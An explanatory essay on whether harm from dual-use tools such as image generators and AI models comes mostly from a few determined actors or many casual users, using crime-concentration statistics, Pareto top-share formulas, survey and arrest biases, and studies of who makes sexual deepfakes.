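# Who Causes Harm with Dual-Use Tools: A Few Determined People or Many Casual Users

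## What the question asks and the kinds of people who misuse tools

A dual-use tool is a tool, service or body of knowledge that has ordinary lawful uses and that people can also use to harm others. Examples include image generators, phone-monitoring apps, 3D printers, laboratory biology and general-purpose AI models. Most of their users do nothing wrong. The question is whether a few committed people cause most of the harm, or whether it mostly adds up from many people who each misuse a tool once or twice because it was available.

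Two cases fall near opposite ends of that range. In autumn 2025, AI-made nude images of a 13-year-old girl and her friends spread through a Louisiana middle school on Snapchat, an app that deletes messages seconds after viewing, so the adults the girls asked for help could not find the images, as Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reported. The authorities eventually charged two boys, but by then one of the victims had been expelled for starting a fight with a boy she accused, according to Education Week's *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025). At the other end is the person who posts hundreds of deepfake videos to a website dedicated to them, such as MrDeepFakes. In November 2023 that site held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 real people, and viewers had watched them more than 1.5 billion times, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual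 Deepfake Marketplace* (2024).

### Casual users, determined actors and suppliers

A *casual user* misuses a tool because it is available and easy to use, and would often stop if it became harder. A *determined actor* wants the harm enough to spend time, money or effort getting past obstacles. A *supplier* designs, hosts or sells the tool that others use to do harm.

Casual users and determined actors differ in how they respond to a *barrier*, which is anything that makes misuse harder, slower, more expensive or riskier, such as a refusal, a fee or an identity check. The number of harmful acts someone commits is a poor guide to which kind of user they are. Someone who makes two hundred fake images because each takes ten seconds may give up once the app requires a passport. Someone who installs a single tracking app after a week of failed attempts would probably keep trying despite a similar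 check.

Criminologists have made a similar distinction. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) described an "anti-social predator", who has already decided to offend and looks for a good opportunity, and a "mundane offender", an otherwise law-abiding person who pads expense claims or drives home drunk and needs an excuse for it. They warned against calling mundane offenders uncommitted, since many repeat the same offence for years. They added a "provoked offender", whom the situation pushes into offending, for instance through pressure from friends. All three are simplified types, and a schoolboy who passes round a fake nude could be partly a mundane offender and partly a provoked one.

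Skill is separate from determination. An abusive partner who wants to read someone's messages may be very determined but have no technical ability. A person who designs printable guns may be highly skilled but never shoot anyone, which makes him a supplier. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, also lists a threat actor's skills, resources and intentions separately. This matters because a new tool usually adds skill more than it changes what people want. It may therefore make the most difference to someone who already had the motive but lacked the means.

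### Four quantities, and several ways to count

The total harm from a tool is the product of four quantities: how many people have access to it, what share of them misuse it (*prevalence*), how often each of those people does so (*frequency*), and how bad each act is (*severity*). The total can therefore be large even when one quantity is tiny. For example, misuse by one person in a million can do more harm than misuse by one in ten if each of the rarer acts is severe enough.

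The same multiplication explains why people can agree on the facts but disagree about who causes most of the harm. Suppose 100,000 people have an image tool and 1,000 of them misuse it. Of these, 990 make one sexual image each, all of different acquaintances. The other ten post 300 videos each and together depict 200 celebrities. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| What one counts | 990 one-time users | 10 prolific users |
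|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 99% | 1% |
| Acts | 25% | 75% |
| Victims | 83% | 17% |
| Damage, if all acts are equally bad | 25% | 75% |
| Damage, if an image of an acquaintance does ten times the harm of a celebrity video | 77% | 23% |

A headteacher who counts victims and a website moderator who counts uploads would both be right, but they would want different things done. In the last two rows, the answer changes with how severe each harm is judged to be, which can't be determined by counting files. Real data have the same ambiguity. The MrDeepFakes figures work out at about eleven videos for each person depicted and some 35,000 views for each video, so the scale of harm on the site looks quite different depending on whether one counts acts, victims or viewings.

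*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), an early survey of deepfakes of all kinds, found both patterns. On the video site Bilibili, more than 90% of the channels that posted deepfakes had posted only one or two, while on YouTube a small number of channels seemed to have the resources to produce many. The survey concluded that defences have to cope with both.

### The case for the determined few

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stark argument that a few people matter most. He imagines that people could make a nuclear bomb with only glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to use one, but any randomly chosen person might, whether out of ideological hatred, for revenge or extortion, because of a delusion, or just to see what would happen. Even if that chance is small, a large enough population would include some people who wanted to.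 Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. If the same team could instead use that year to make a disease agent that kills billions, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

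Reducing the number of such people helps less than one would hope. Nobody knows how many people willing to destroy civilization it would take to do so with a future technology; it might be one or thousands. Suppose the possible numbers span three to six tenfold steps, and each step is equally likely. Halving the group then averts disaster only if the number required lies between the group's new size and its old one, a band about three-tenths of a step wide. That band covers 5 to 10% of the possibilities, which matches Bostrom's rough estimate of how much halving the group would cut the risk.

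Bostrom's argument is conditional, and he leaves open whether any such technology is waiting to be found. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, was sceptical of the related claim that small groups are already becoming able to do more damage. He had yet to see a data series that showed it for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worried that policy made for very unlikely extremes goes wrong, as law made for extreme cases does. These points don't refute Bostrom, but they do mean that his reasoning applies where a single act could be catastrophic and is little help in working out who makes fake nudes.

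For more ordinary harms, the best statement is *The power few*, by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman (2007). Sherman's "power few" are the small percentage of offenders, victims, places or police officers that account for the most harm in any distribution of it. He discussed the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's example of "Million Dollar Murray", a homeless man in Reno whose emergency health care alone cost the city more than a million dollars. Denver responded to the same pattern by giving each of its most expensive homeless people an apartment and a full-time caretaker. This cost about $15,000 a year per person, compared with $45,000 for dealing with the crises. Gladwell found it unfair that the people who caused the most trouble got the most help. Sherman thought that concentrating on the few might be morally preferable if it worked, especially when it meant supporting them.

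Sherman offered the idea as a hypothesis about where experiments in crime prevention would find large effects. He noted that the skew varies, from cases where 3% of the places or people at risk account for all of a problem to cases with no visible skew. So nobody can assume the idea applies to stalking apps or AI models without looking at the data.

Bostrom and Sherman both focus on a few people, but they describe very different ones. The people Sherman describes matter because they act repeatedly, which leaves a record of arrests, complaints or hospital bills. Bostrom is concerned with what one person could do in a single act, possibly with no earlier record.

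### The case for the casual many

Felson and Clarke (1998) argue in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a report for the British Home Office, that "easy or tempting opportunities entice people into criminal action". They point out that when a shop makes theft easy, more people steal and each thief steals more efficiently. In the terms used above, the shop's layout raises prevalence and very likely frequency too, without changing anyone's character. Felson and Clarke also cite experiments from the 1920s in which researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, to lie about it and to take coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time.

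Applied to dual-use tools, the claim is that many people briefly want to humiliate a classmate or check on a girlfriend, and that in the past the urge usually passed before they could act on it. An app that works in a minute lets them act while they still want to.

Felson and Clarke's most striking evidence concerns suicide, an act that few would call casual. In 1958 household gas, which then contained a lot of carbon monoxide, accounted for 2,637 of the 5,298 suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers later switched to less poisonous gas and then to natural gas. By 1977 gas suicides had fallen to eight, and the total had fallen to 3,944. They conclude that people did not turn wholesale to other methods. That seems right, but their table shows suicides by other methods rising by nearly 1,300 over the same years, so the total fell by only about half as much as gas suicides did. Some of that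 rise may be *displacement*, the move of harmful activity to another tool or place after one is closed. Some may reflect a general increase also seen in other European countries at the time. Even if all of it was displacement, removing an easy method saved many people who had seemed very determined.

Felson and Clarke hold that opportunity plays a part in all crime, including carefully planned murder. If so, a drop in harm after someone adds a barrier does not prove that casual users had been causing the harm, because the barrier may also have stopped some determined people.

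Many casual users can also do serious damage in total. Bostrom's paper includes a counterpart to the easy bomb, which he illustrates with a worse version of global warming. A great many people each do something slightly harmful for a small gain, and the combined harm is devastating. He guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half of humanity. In that situation, one bad actor in a million would make no difference to the total.

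### Few suppliers, many users

Many people may do the harm while only a few make it possible, which is compatible with either view of the users. More than 200 "nudifier" services let customers with no technical skill turn an uploaded photo into a sexual image within minutes, according to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), and these services build on openly available AI models that other people developed. Hosting can be even more concentrated. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 1,271 deepfake models for the image generator Flux on two platforms, and 1,085 of them were on Civitai.

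Suppliers are few only relative to users. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* reports over 1,700 paid services for making deepfakes. Suppliers' share of the harm also overlaps with users' share. When a boy makes a fake nude with an app, the harm counts toward both his share and the app operator's, so "suppliers cause most of it" and "casual users cause most of it" can both be true.

Sherman's work allows for this, because his "few" can be places. About 10% of Milwaukee's taverns accounted for over half of the city's tavern violence in the late 1980s, and a city with that problem might do better to deal with the landlords than with every drinker. Whether the same approach works for software depends on whether users move to a replacement when a service closes. Determined users will look for one, but casual users may not bother. It also depends on whether the tool can be shut down. The maker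 of an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, has no control over later use, and closing the download page leaves every existing copy working.

### What turns on the answer

If casual users cause most of the harm, it makes sense to put a small obstacle in place for every user. Searching for culprits would achieve little, because each has misused the tool only once or twice and looks like everybody else. If a prolific few cause most of the harm, it makes more sense to find them, because an obstacle for everyone would mainly annoy innocent users. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in AI policy. A rule that stops a language model from producing any text about violence also stops novelists from using it to write violent scenes, whereas restricting only the accounts that repeatedly produce bad material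 leaves most users alone. They accept blunt limits where the possible harm is severe enough.

The few determined people Bostrom describes are hard to stop, because a small obstacle will not deter them and they may give no warning. That is why he discusses surveillance of whole populations. He suggests more modestly that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of everyone owning a machine that makes it.

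The type of barrier matters, as well as how hard it is to get past. Cornish and Clarke expected reminders of the rules and appeals to conscience to work on mundane offenders but not on predators, who respond only to effort, risk and reward. A warning screen that requires users to confirm they have a person's consent might therefore stop quite a few schoolboys without stopping any dedicated stalkers.

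Choosing well requires knowing which pattern a given tool has, but the people who misuse it have reason to hide what they do. Goldstein and Sastry note that this secrecy causes selection effects in any record of misuse. Court files and company reports include only offenders who were caught, and someone who uploads three hundred files gives investigators far more chances to catch them than someone who uploads one.

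## How to measure whether a few people cause most of a harm

The *concentration* of a harm is the share of it that the most active people cause, for example the top 5, 10 or 20%. To calculate the share for the top 10%, a researcher records how much harm each person in a group did, ranks the people from most harm to least, and divides the harm done by the first 10% of them by the total for the group.

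Suppose that in a school year group of 100 pupils, ten made a total of 20 fake nude images. One made eight, another made three, another made two, and the other seven made one each. The most active pupil made 40% of the images, and the top two made 55%. A concentration curve plots this running total against the share of the ten pupils counted so far, starting with the most active. The line is straight if all ten made the same number, and it bows further the more unequal their numbers are.

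Some researchers start from the least active instead, which gives a Lorenz curve. Eck, Lee and colleagues did this in *Compared to what?* (2017), a study of how crime clusters in places and among people, and reduced each curve to a Gini coefficient. This is the area between the curve and the straight line, divided by the whole area under the straight line. It is 0 when everyone does the same amount and close to 1 when one person does everything. A single number makes it easy to compare two cities, but curves of different shapes can have the same Gini coefficient, so top shares are more useful for asking whether a few people do most of the harm.

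Luck alone produces some concentration. In a town where everyone is equally likely to offend and people commit an average of one offence a year at random, over a third would commit none in a given year, a few would commit four or more, and the top 10% would account for about 30% of the offences. The following year a different 10% would be on top, so identifying the first group would be pointless. A large top share therefore isn't enough to show that a distinct group of dangerous people exists. It helps to know whether the same people stay at the top from year to year.

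Concentration is also very common. Eck and colleagues list dozens of examples, such as the roughly 5% of American gun owners who have half of the country's civilian guns and the 1% of Amazon tree species that hold half of the forest's stored carbon. They recommend assuming that something is concentrated until data show otherwise. That seems a reasonable starting point for misuse of a tool too, but the choice of controls depends on how concentrated the misuse is, which this assumption leaves open.

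### The top 10% of the population or of offenders

In the school example, the top 10% of the image-makers is one pupil, who made 40% of the images. The top 10% of the whole year group is ten pupils, who made all the images. Both figures are correct, and confusing them is the most common error in discussions of concentration.

Prevalence, the share of people who commit the harmful act at all, links concentration among offenders to concentration in the whole population. If one person in ten commits the act, the top 10% of offenders are the top 1% of the population. A rare act always looks highly concentrated in the population. If only 2% of people commit it, they are responsible for all of it even if each does it exactly once, so this concentration is no evidence of a prolific few.

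The best-known figures on crime come from a study that the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues published in 1972. They counted the juvenile police contacts of boys who were born in Philadelphia in 1945 and still lived there ten years later. Boys with at least five contacts, whom they labelled "chronic" offenders, were 6% of all the boys and accounted for about 52% of the contacts. But only about a third of the boys had any contact, so chronic offenders made up 18% of the offenders. On average they had about five times as many contacts as the other offenders, which is a big difference, but smaller than readers might expect from hearing that 6% of the boys accounted for half the contacts.

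To find out whether such results are typical, Martinez, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Ravenous Wolves Revisited*, looked for every study in English that reported how crime was spread over the people who might commit it. They started with publications that cited the Philadelphia study, then searched databases and reference lists. Of the 73 studies they found, they used the 30 that gave at least two points on a concentration curve. Fifteen of these had data on whole populations and 27 had data on offenders only; some had both. The team pooled the points for each type of data and fitted a smooth curve to them.

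The most active 10% of people accounted for about 66% of crime. Among offenders alone, the most active 10% accounted for about 41% and the most active 20% for about 58%. The share for the top 10% of offenders stayed between 37% and 43% for men and women, for young people and adults, and for the United States and other countries, though there were few studies of women.

On these figures, the top 20% of people in a whole population account for around 80% of crime. Criminologists sometimes cite this "80/20 rule" as a claim about offenders alone, which these figures contradict. The review seems to contain a similar mistake. In a passage on whole populations, it reports that the top 10% of young people account for about 37% of crime and the top 10% of adults for about 41%. Elsewhere it reports that the top 5% of those same populations account for 47% or more. The top 10% includes the top 5%, so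 its share can't be smaller, and the lower figures almost certainly refer to offenders.

Places show the same effect. In Cincinnati, Eck and colleagues found crime much more concentrated among addresses than among neighbourhoods, mainly because about 83% of addresses had no crime, while every neighbourhood had some. From a wider review, they concluded that crime is no more concentrated among addresses than among larger areas when places without crime are excluded.

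For the question of who misuses a tool, the figure for offenders is usually more informative. It suggests that for ordinary crime, the top tenth of offenders commit about 41% of recorded acts, with the other nine-tenths committing about 59%. Applying this to deepfakes or AI models requires caution, because most of the studies counted arrests, police contacts or convictions, which are not a full count of offences. They also generally counted each one equally, so the top tenth's share of the damage could be far from 41%.

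### A formula for the top share

One can infer little about the rest of the curve from a single top share without assuming a shape for the curve. People usually assume that very unequal quantities, such as wealth, follow a Pareto distribution. In this distribution, if every offender commits at least *m* acts, the share of offenders who commit more than *x* acts is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. The number *a* determines how quickly that share falls as *x* rises, and a smaller *a* means a more unequal distribution. When *a* is 1.63, for instance, doubling *x* reduces the share to about a third of its previous value.

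The top share follows in a few steps:

1. Let *p* be the top fraction of offenders, such as 0.1. Setting (*m*/*x*)^*a* equal to *p* shows that this group starts at *m* × *p*^(−1/*a*) acts.
2. In a Pareto distribution, the average among people above any threshold is the threshold times *a*/(*a*−1). The average for all offenders is *m* times the same factor.
3. The top group's average is therefore *p*^(−1/*a*) times the general average. Multiplying by the group's size, *p*, gives its share of the total:

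**share of the top *p* = *p*^(1−1/*a*)**

Taleb and Douady (2014) give the formula in this form in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*. The formula works only if *a* is greater than 1, because otherwise the average is infinite. Some authors, including Newman in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, use an exponent that is larger by one, so it helps to check which exponent a source uses before putting it into the formula.

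Fitting the formula to the review's 41% means solving 0.41 = 0.1^(1−1/*a*), which gives 1−1/*a* = 0.387 and an *a* of about 1.63. The predicted share for the top 20% is then 0.2^0.387, or about 54%, compared with the 58% that Martinez and colleagues reported. For the top 18% of offenders, the formula predicts 51%, close to the 52% in Philadelphia, but this is weak confirmation because data on the Philadelphia boys probably contributed to the 41%. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) shows that an exact 80/20 split requires an *a* of about 1.16, so crime among offenders is much less concentrated than that.

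Martinez and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve rather than a Pareto distribution. In their curve, each doubling of the share of offenders adds 17 percentage points to the share of crime they account for. The curve gives about 97% of crime for all offenders, close to the correct 100%. But it reaches zero at about 2% of offenders, so it gives the most active 1% a negative share of crime. The Pareto formula gives them about 17%.

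Both curves describe the middle of the range fairly well, but they differ most at the very top, where the most determined people may be. Measuring what the top 1% do therefore requires the original counts, from a group large enough that 1% is more than a handful of people. The formula also assumes that everyone has done at least *m* acts, so it can't describe a whole population in which most people do nothing.

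### Counting acts and counting damage

How well a policy seems to work also depends on whether one counts acts or damage. Suppose 10,000 casual users of a tool each commit one harmful act that does 1 unit of damage, while ten determined actors each commit 100 acts that each do 50 units.

| | 10,000 casual users | 10 determined actors |
|---|---|---|
| Acts per person | 1 | 100 |
| Severity of each act | 1 | 50 |
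| Total acts | 10,000 (91%) | 1,000 (9%) |
| Total damage | 10,000 (17%) | 50,000 (83%) |

One in a thousand offenders is a determined actor. Each determined actor acts 100 times as often as a casual user and does 50 times as much damage per act, and so does 5,000 times as much damage overall. As a result, determined actors cause 83% of the damage even though casual users commit 91% of the acts.

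A barrier that stopped nine in ten casual users and no determined actors would cut the number of acts by 82% but the damage by only 15%. Arresting half of the determined actors would cut acts by less than 5% and damage by 42%. An official who tracked the number of complaints would conclude that the barrier was very effective and that the arrests were not worth the money.

The result depends heavily on the severity of 50. If the determined actors' acts were only ten times as severe as the casual users', the two groups would do equal damage. If all acts were equally severe, casual users would cause 91% of the damage, the same as their share of the acts. Anyone who reports that a few people cause most of a harm should therefore state how they weighted severity, or say that they counted every act equally.

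### Heavy tails across people and across events

A *heavy-tailed distribution* has a few very large values that make up much of the total. The values can belong to people, as when a few offenders cause far more harm than the rest, or to events, as when a few attacks kill far more people than the others. Evidence of a heavy tail across events isn't evidence of one across people, or vice versa.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) provides the standard evidence on events, using a database of terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006. It analyses 10,878 attacks that injured or killed someone, of which 9,101 were deadly. The average deadly attack killed about four people. The worst, at the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. That attack accounts for about 7% of all deaths in the database, even though the database counts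 the attacks in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania that day as three events.

Death tolls above a threshold of 12 fitted a Pareto distribution well. Clauset and colleagues give an exponent of 2.38, which corresponds to an *a* of 1.38 in the formula above. If the fit is right, the deadliest 10% of attacks above the threshold should account for about 53% of the deaths from those attacks. The pattern held for different kinds of weapon, although the average number of people injured or killed per attack was 2.4 with knives, 4.1 with firearms and 18.9 with explosives.

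Clauset and colleagues concluded that huge attacks need no special explanation, because small and large ones fit a single distribution. Clauset and Woodard were more cautious about the distribution's shape in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012). The 2007 paper had rejected the log-normal distribution, a common alternative to the Pareto, but using 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007, they found that the log-normal and another heavy-tailed curve were also plausible. The evidence for a heavy tail is therefore strong, but its exact form is uncertain. The tail also differs between conflicts. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) reports that a broad survey of conflicts and terrorism found exponents from 1.37, which implies extreme inequality, to 5.21, which implies quite mild inequality.

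None of this shows how the deaths are distributed among individual terrorists, because the database lists attacks. One attack may involve a lone gunman or a large team, and one organization may carry out hundreds of attacks. If every attacker acted alone and only once, ranking people would be the same as ranking attacks, and the few who caused much of the harm would resemble the people Bostrom worries about. Sherman's "power few" are closer to the opposite case, in which a man who sends a thousand threatening messages can dominate a ranking of people even though no single message stands out.

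### Why short records miss the worst

When a few rare events make up much of a total, a short record will probably not contain them, and an average or top share calculated from it will then be too low. Newman shows that the expected largest value keeps growing with the number of observations, in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*) in the notation used here. For terrorist attacks, where *a* is 1.38, a record with ten times as many attacks should have a worst attack about five times as deadly.

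Clauset and Woodard used the record of all other attacks to estimate the probability of at least one attack as deadly as that on the World Trade Center between 1968 and 2007. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the curve they fitted. Such an attack was therefore not wildly improbable, but forty years of similar terrorism would more often than not have passed without one. The next worst attack in their data killed about 500 people, and without the World Trade Center attack, a researcher might have mistaken that for the upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found the same problem in wars. From 565 conflicts over two thousand years, they estimated that the true average death toll was at least 1.5 times the average in the record.

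Samples also tend to understate top shares. Taleb and Douady simulated a very unequal Pareto distribution, with an *a* of 1.1, in which the top 1%'s true share of the total is 65.8%. In samples of 1,000, the top 1% held only 40.5% on average, and even samples of 100 million gave a figure about five percentage points too low. The error shrinks quickly as *a* rises, so it should be much smaller for ordinary crime. They also proved that averaging the top shares of separate groups understates the top share of all the groups combined. If ten websites each report how much their own top 1% of users did, the average will tend to understate concentration across all ten.

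In the worked example above, a researcher who interviewed 1,000 of the 10,010 offenders, chosen at random, would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten determined actors. In that case, the researcher would find only people who had each done one minor act, and might well conclude that there was no dangerous minority.

Longer records help only if the world stays much the same. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) points out that a forecast made in 1864 from history alone would have predicted that no American president would be killed in office over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three. Many dual-use tools are only a few years old and change quickly, so their records are short and soon out of date.

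### Arrests

The worked example illustrates how strong selection effects in police files can be. Suppose the police have a 1% chance of catching the person responsible for each act. They would catch about 100 of the 10,000 casual users. Someone who does 100 acts has a 63% chance of being caught at least once, so the police would catch about six of the ten determined actors. Determined actors are 0.1% of the offenders but would be about 6% of those arrested.

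The distortion can become much bigger after an arrest. If detectives search each suspect's phone and find everything that person ever did, the case files will contain about 100 acts by casual users and 630 by determined actors. Determined actors would then appear to have committed 86% of the acts, when the true figure is 9%. If the police treated every act separately and recorded only the act that led to each arrest, the share in the files would be roughly correct. Anyone using a top share from court cases therefore needs to know whether it includes offences discovered only after the arrest.

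The bias can also run the other way, since prolific offenders may be careful. If the ten determined actors hide their tracks so well that each act has only a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an arrest, each actor has about a 1% chance of ever being caught. The files would then most likely contain only casual users. Police records thus over-represent people who are prolific or careless, and which kind predominates depends on how well the prolific ones hide. Officers may also stop a boy more often if they already know him, which would add to his recorded contacts and make the crime in a study like Philadelphia's look more concentrated than it was.

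### Surveys

Anonymous surveys can reach offenders whom the police never caught, but they measure rare behaviour poorly. Suppose 1% of people have done something and admit it, and 1% of everyone else ticks "yes" by mistake or as a joke. The survey will report about 2%, and half of the people who said yes will be innocent. If the true rate is 3%, about a quarter will be innocent. If the true rate is 1% but half of the real offenders deny it, two-thirds will be innocent. This is a serious problem for surveys about making sexual deepfakes, which few people are likely to admit to.

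False answers at this level are common. StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) describes an American study of young people in which 45 of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy, or 0.8%, also reported that they had been virgins at the time. In telephone surveys, between 4% and 10% of people said they were members of the National Rifle Association, when its dues-paying members made up about 1.5% of American adults. The statistician Andrew Gelman's *It's JAMA time, baby! Junk science presented as public health research* (2025) repeats that example from a 1997 article by David Hemenway. Gelman was criticizing a survey in which 7% of American adults said they had been at the scene of a mass shooting, when a rough count of shootings and bystanders came to less than 1%. Readers of the post pointed out that some of that gap may reflect different ideas of what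 being at the scene means, but false answers could easily account for much of it.

Estimates of how often Americans use guns in self-defence range from 108,000 to 2.5 million times a year, depending on the survey. *Defensive Gun Uses*, which reports another such survey, explains that a few false reports can produce a large overestimate even if every real user stays silent. Surveys of any rare bad behaviour can overstate it in the same way, because false reports from the many people who didn't do it can outnumber the real cases that others hide out of embarrassment.

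Even a tiny error rate can produce a false finding about a small group. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner imagine a survey of 19,500 American citizens and 500 non-citizens in which 0.1% of the citizens tick the wrong box. About 19 citizens then appear as non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote, the data will show about 13 non-citizen voters even if no non-citizen voted. They argue that this explains a widely reported claim that non-citizens were voting in American elections. Among the 85 people who had called themselves non-citizens in two successive surveys, they found no confirmed voters for 2010.

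False answers can also make it look as if a few people commit most of the misuse. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 people, 20 have misused a tool once each, and one other person claims as a joke to have done it 100 times. The data will show 21 offenders, one of whom committed 83% of the acts. Excluding such extreme answers would fix this, but it would also exclude anyone who really had misused the tool 100 times.

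How a survey finds its respondents considerably affects its results. In opt-in online polls, which people join for a reward, some respondents click through as fast as they can. When the Pew Research Center tested one such poll, 12% of young people said they were qualified to operate a nuclear submarine, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*. Pew found very few such answers in surveys that chose respondents at random. Filtering out bad respondents afterwards is less reliable than random selection. Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways to do it, and one of them, checking respondents against voter records, made the results less accurate because it removed genuine people.

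### Accounts

Companies can often count what their users do without asking them, which avoids false answers and does not depend on arrests. But they count accounts rather than people, and the customer records of services that attack websites for a fee have the same limitation. An account shared by a group of friends or a business can look like one extremely active person. Newman gives an extreme example from telephone data, in which one AT&T customer's number received 375,746 calls in a day, or about 260 a minute, and obviously had many people answering it.

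The opposite error is probably more important for misuse, because people who expect a ban have a reason to open several accounts. If each of the ten determined actors in the worked example spread their 100 acts over 20 accounts, no account would have more than five acts. The ten busiest accounts would then have done less than 0.5% of all acts, even though the ten busiest people did 9%. A company can link some of these accounts if they share a payment card, device or internet address. This works best on people who don't try to keep their accounts separate, so it is most likely to miss the most determined users.

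## Who makes sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fake nude or sexual image, video or recording of a real person, usually made without their consent. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in late 2017, according to *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). Making such a video took time and some skill, because it meant collecting many pictures of the target and training face-swapping software on them. Websites and apps later reduced the work to uploading one photo. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), a man who made sexual images of his friends said he had "literally Googled it", found a website and put the picture in.

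Even then, the maker had to take four steps, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026): find a tool, upload a picture of the target, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, combined them into one. A user could reply to someone's photo with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread for anyone to see. If casual users make most sexual deepfakes, a change like this should lead many people who had never made one to start.

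### How many people do it

Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. They estimated that 1.8% of adults had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of someone else. About 1.0% had made it, 0.7% had shared it and 1.0% had threatened to share it. Rates ranged from 0.3% in Belgium to 2.6% in the United States. Slightly more people, 2.2%, said that someone had done one of these things to them.

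If each victim had a single offender, those two figures would mean barely more than one victim per offender, as expected if most offenders were casual users with one target in mind. This evidence is weak, because victims can't report images they don't know about, such as those that stay on the maker's phone, and a survey of the public includes almost none of the celebrities whom prolific makers favour.

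Umbach later worked with a partly different team on a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake. The rates were 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. Each country supplied about 2,400 people, but the overall figure is lower than the 4.1% average of the three rates, probably because the researchers weighted the countries by population, as in the ten-country survey. Americans make up more than three-quarters of the adults in the three countries, and weighting that way gives 3.2%. The overall figure is therefore close to the US rate, which is less than half the UK rate.

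The two surveys are poor support for the common assumption that easier tools have multiplied the number of offenders, although they can seem to show that the share of people doing this nearly doubled. The American figure was 2.6% both times, while the Australian figure rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. The first survey didn't cover the UK. It also counted only videos, while the later one asked about photos too, so the figures should have risen even if people's behavior hadn't changed. A moderate rise in the US could still have gone unnoticed, because each American figure rests on only about 40 to 60 people who said yes.

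Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2022 Flynn and another team published a survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Around 8% admitted to such behaviour and over 14% reported being victims, but the survey counted any digitally altered sexual image, whether or not AI had produced it.

The surveys can also overcount or undercount offenders. A 1% rate of false "yes" answers would account for nearly a third of the apparent offenders in the three-country survey. But some real offenders will have denied what they did, and others may not have realized the question applied to them. Someone who asked a chatbot to put a colleague in a bikini, for example, might not consider the result a "nude/sexual image". The later survey asked people only about things they had done as adults to other adults, so it leaves out schoolboys who faked pictures of classmates.

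Data on teenagers come mostly from victims. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, from the child-protection organization ICMEC Australia, describes a nationally representative survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. AI featured in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse, which ICMEC calls the first such measurement for a whole population. The figure does not show whether the perpetrators were classmates or adult strangers, or how many there were.

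Far more people view sexual deepfakes than make them. In the three-country survey, 18% of respondents (29% of men and 8% of women) had deliberately viewed one, most often out of curiosity. That is more than five times the share who admitted to making or sharing one, or threatening to.

These percentages don't show how often people did these things. The three-country questionnaire asked people how many times they had shared such an image, but Hedrih reports only the percentages of people who had done a given act at least once.

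### Motives and targets

In the three-country survey, people who had made sexual deepfakes most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off. Those who had shared them mostly said they did it for fun or as a joke. The most common targets were current and former sexual partners. Wanting to destroy the target's reputation was a motive for 22% of makers and 26% of sharers, by their own account, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers said they did it for money. Fewer than 300 people in the sample admitted to making or sharing sexual deepfakes, so each percentage could be off by several points.

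The most common answers sound like those of casual users, but people may also say "it was a joke" to avoid admitting a worse motive. Few people have a reason to falsely claim that they planned to ruin somebody. The reported share with hostile motives is therefore probably too low, unless careless respondents ticked every box.

In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten Australians who had made or shared sexual deepfakes and 15 who had been victims, all found through a recruitment company. Eight of the ten offenders were men, and their average age was 37, much older than the schoolboys in most news stories. When asked why they did it, the offenders cited curiosity about the technology, revenge and the approval of friends. Four victims described another motive, extortion, in which a stranger threatened to send fake nudes to their friends unless they paid.

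Some of the ten closely resembled casual users. One had fakes of his friends printed on T-shirts for stag parties. Another said he was "really surprised at how easy it was" and found it "quite scary". A third, who made images of women, said his friends were in awe of his skill and nobody told him to stop.

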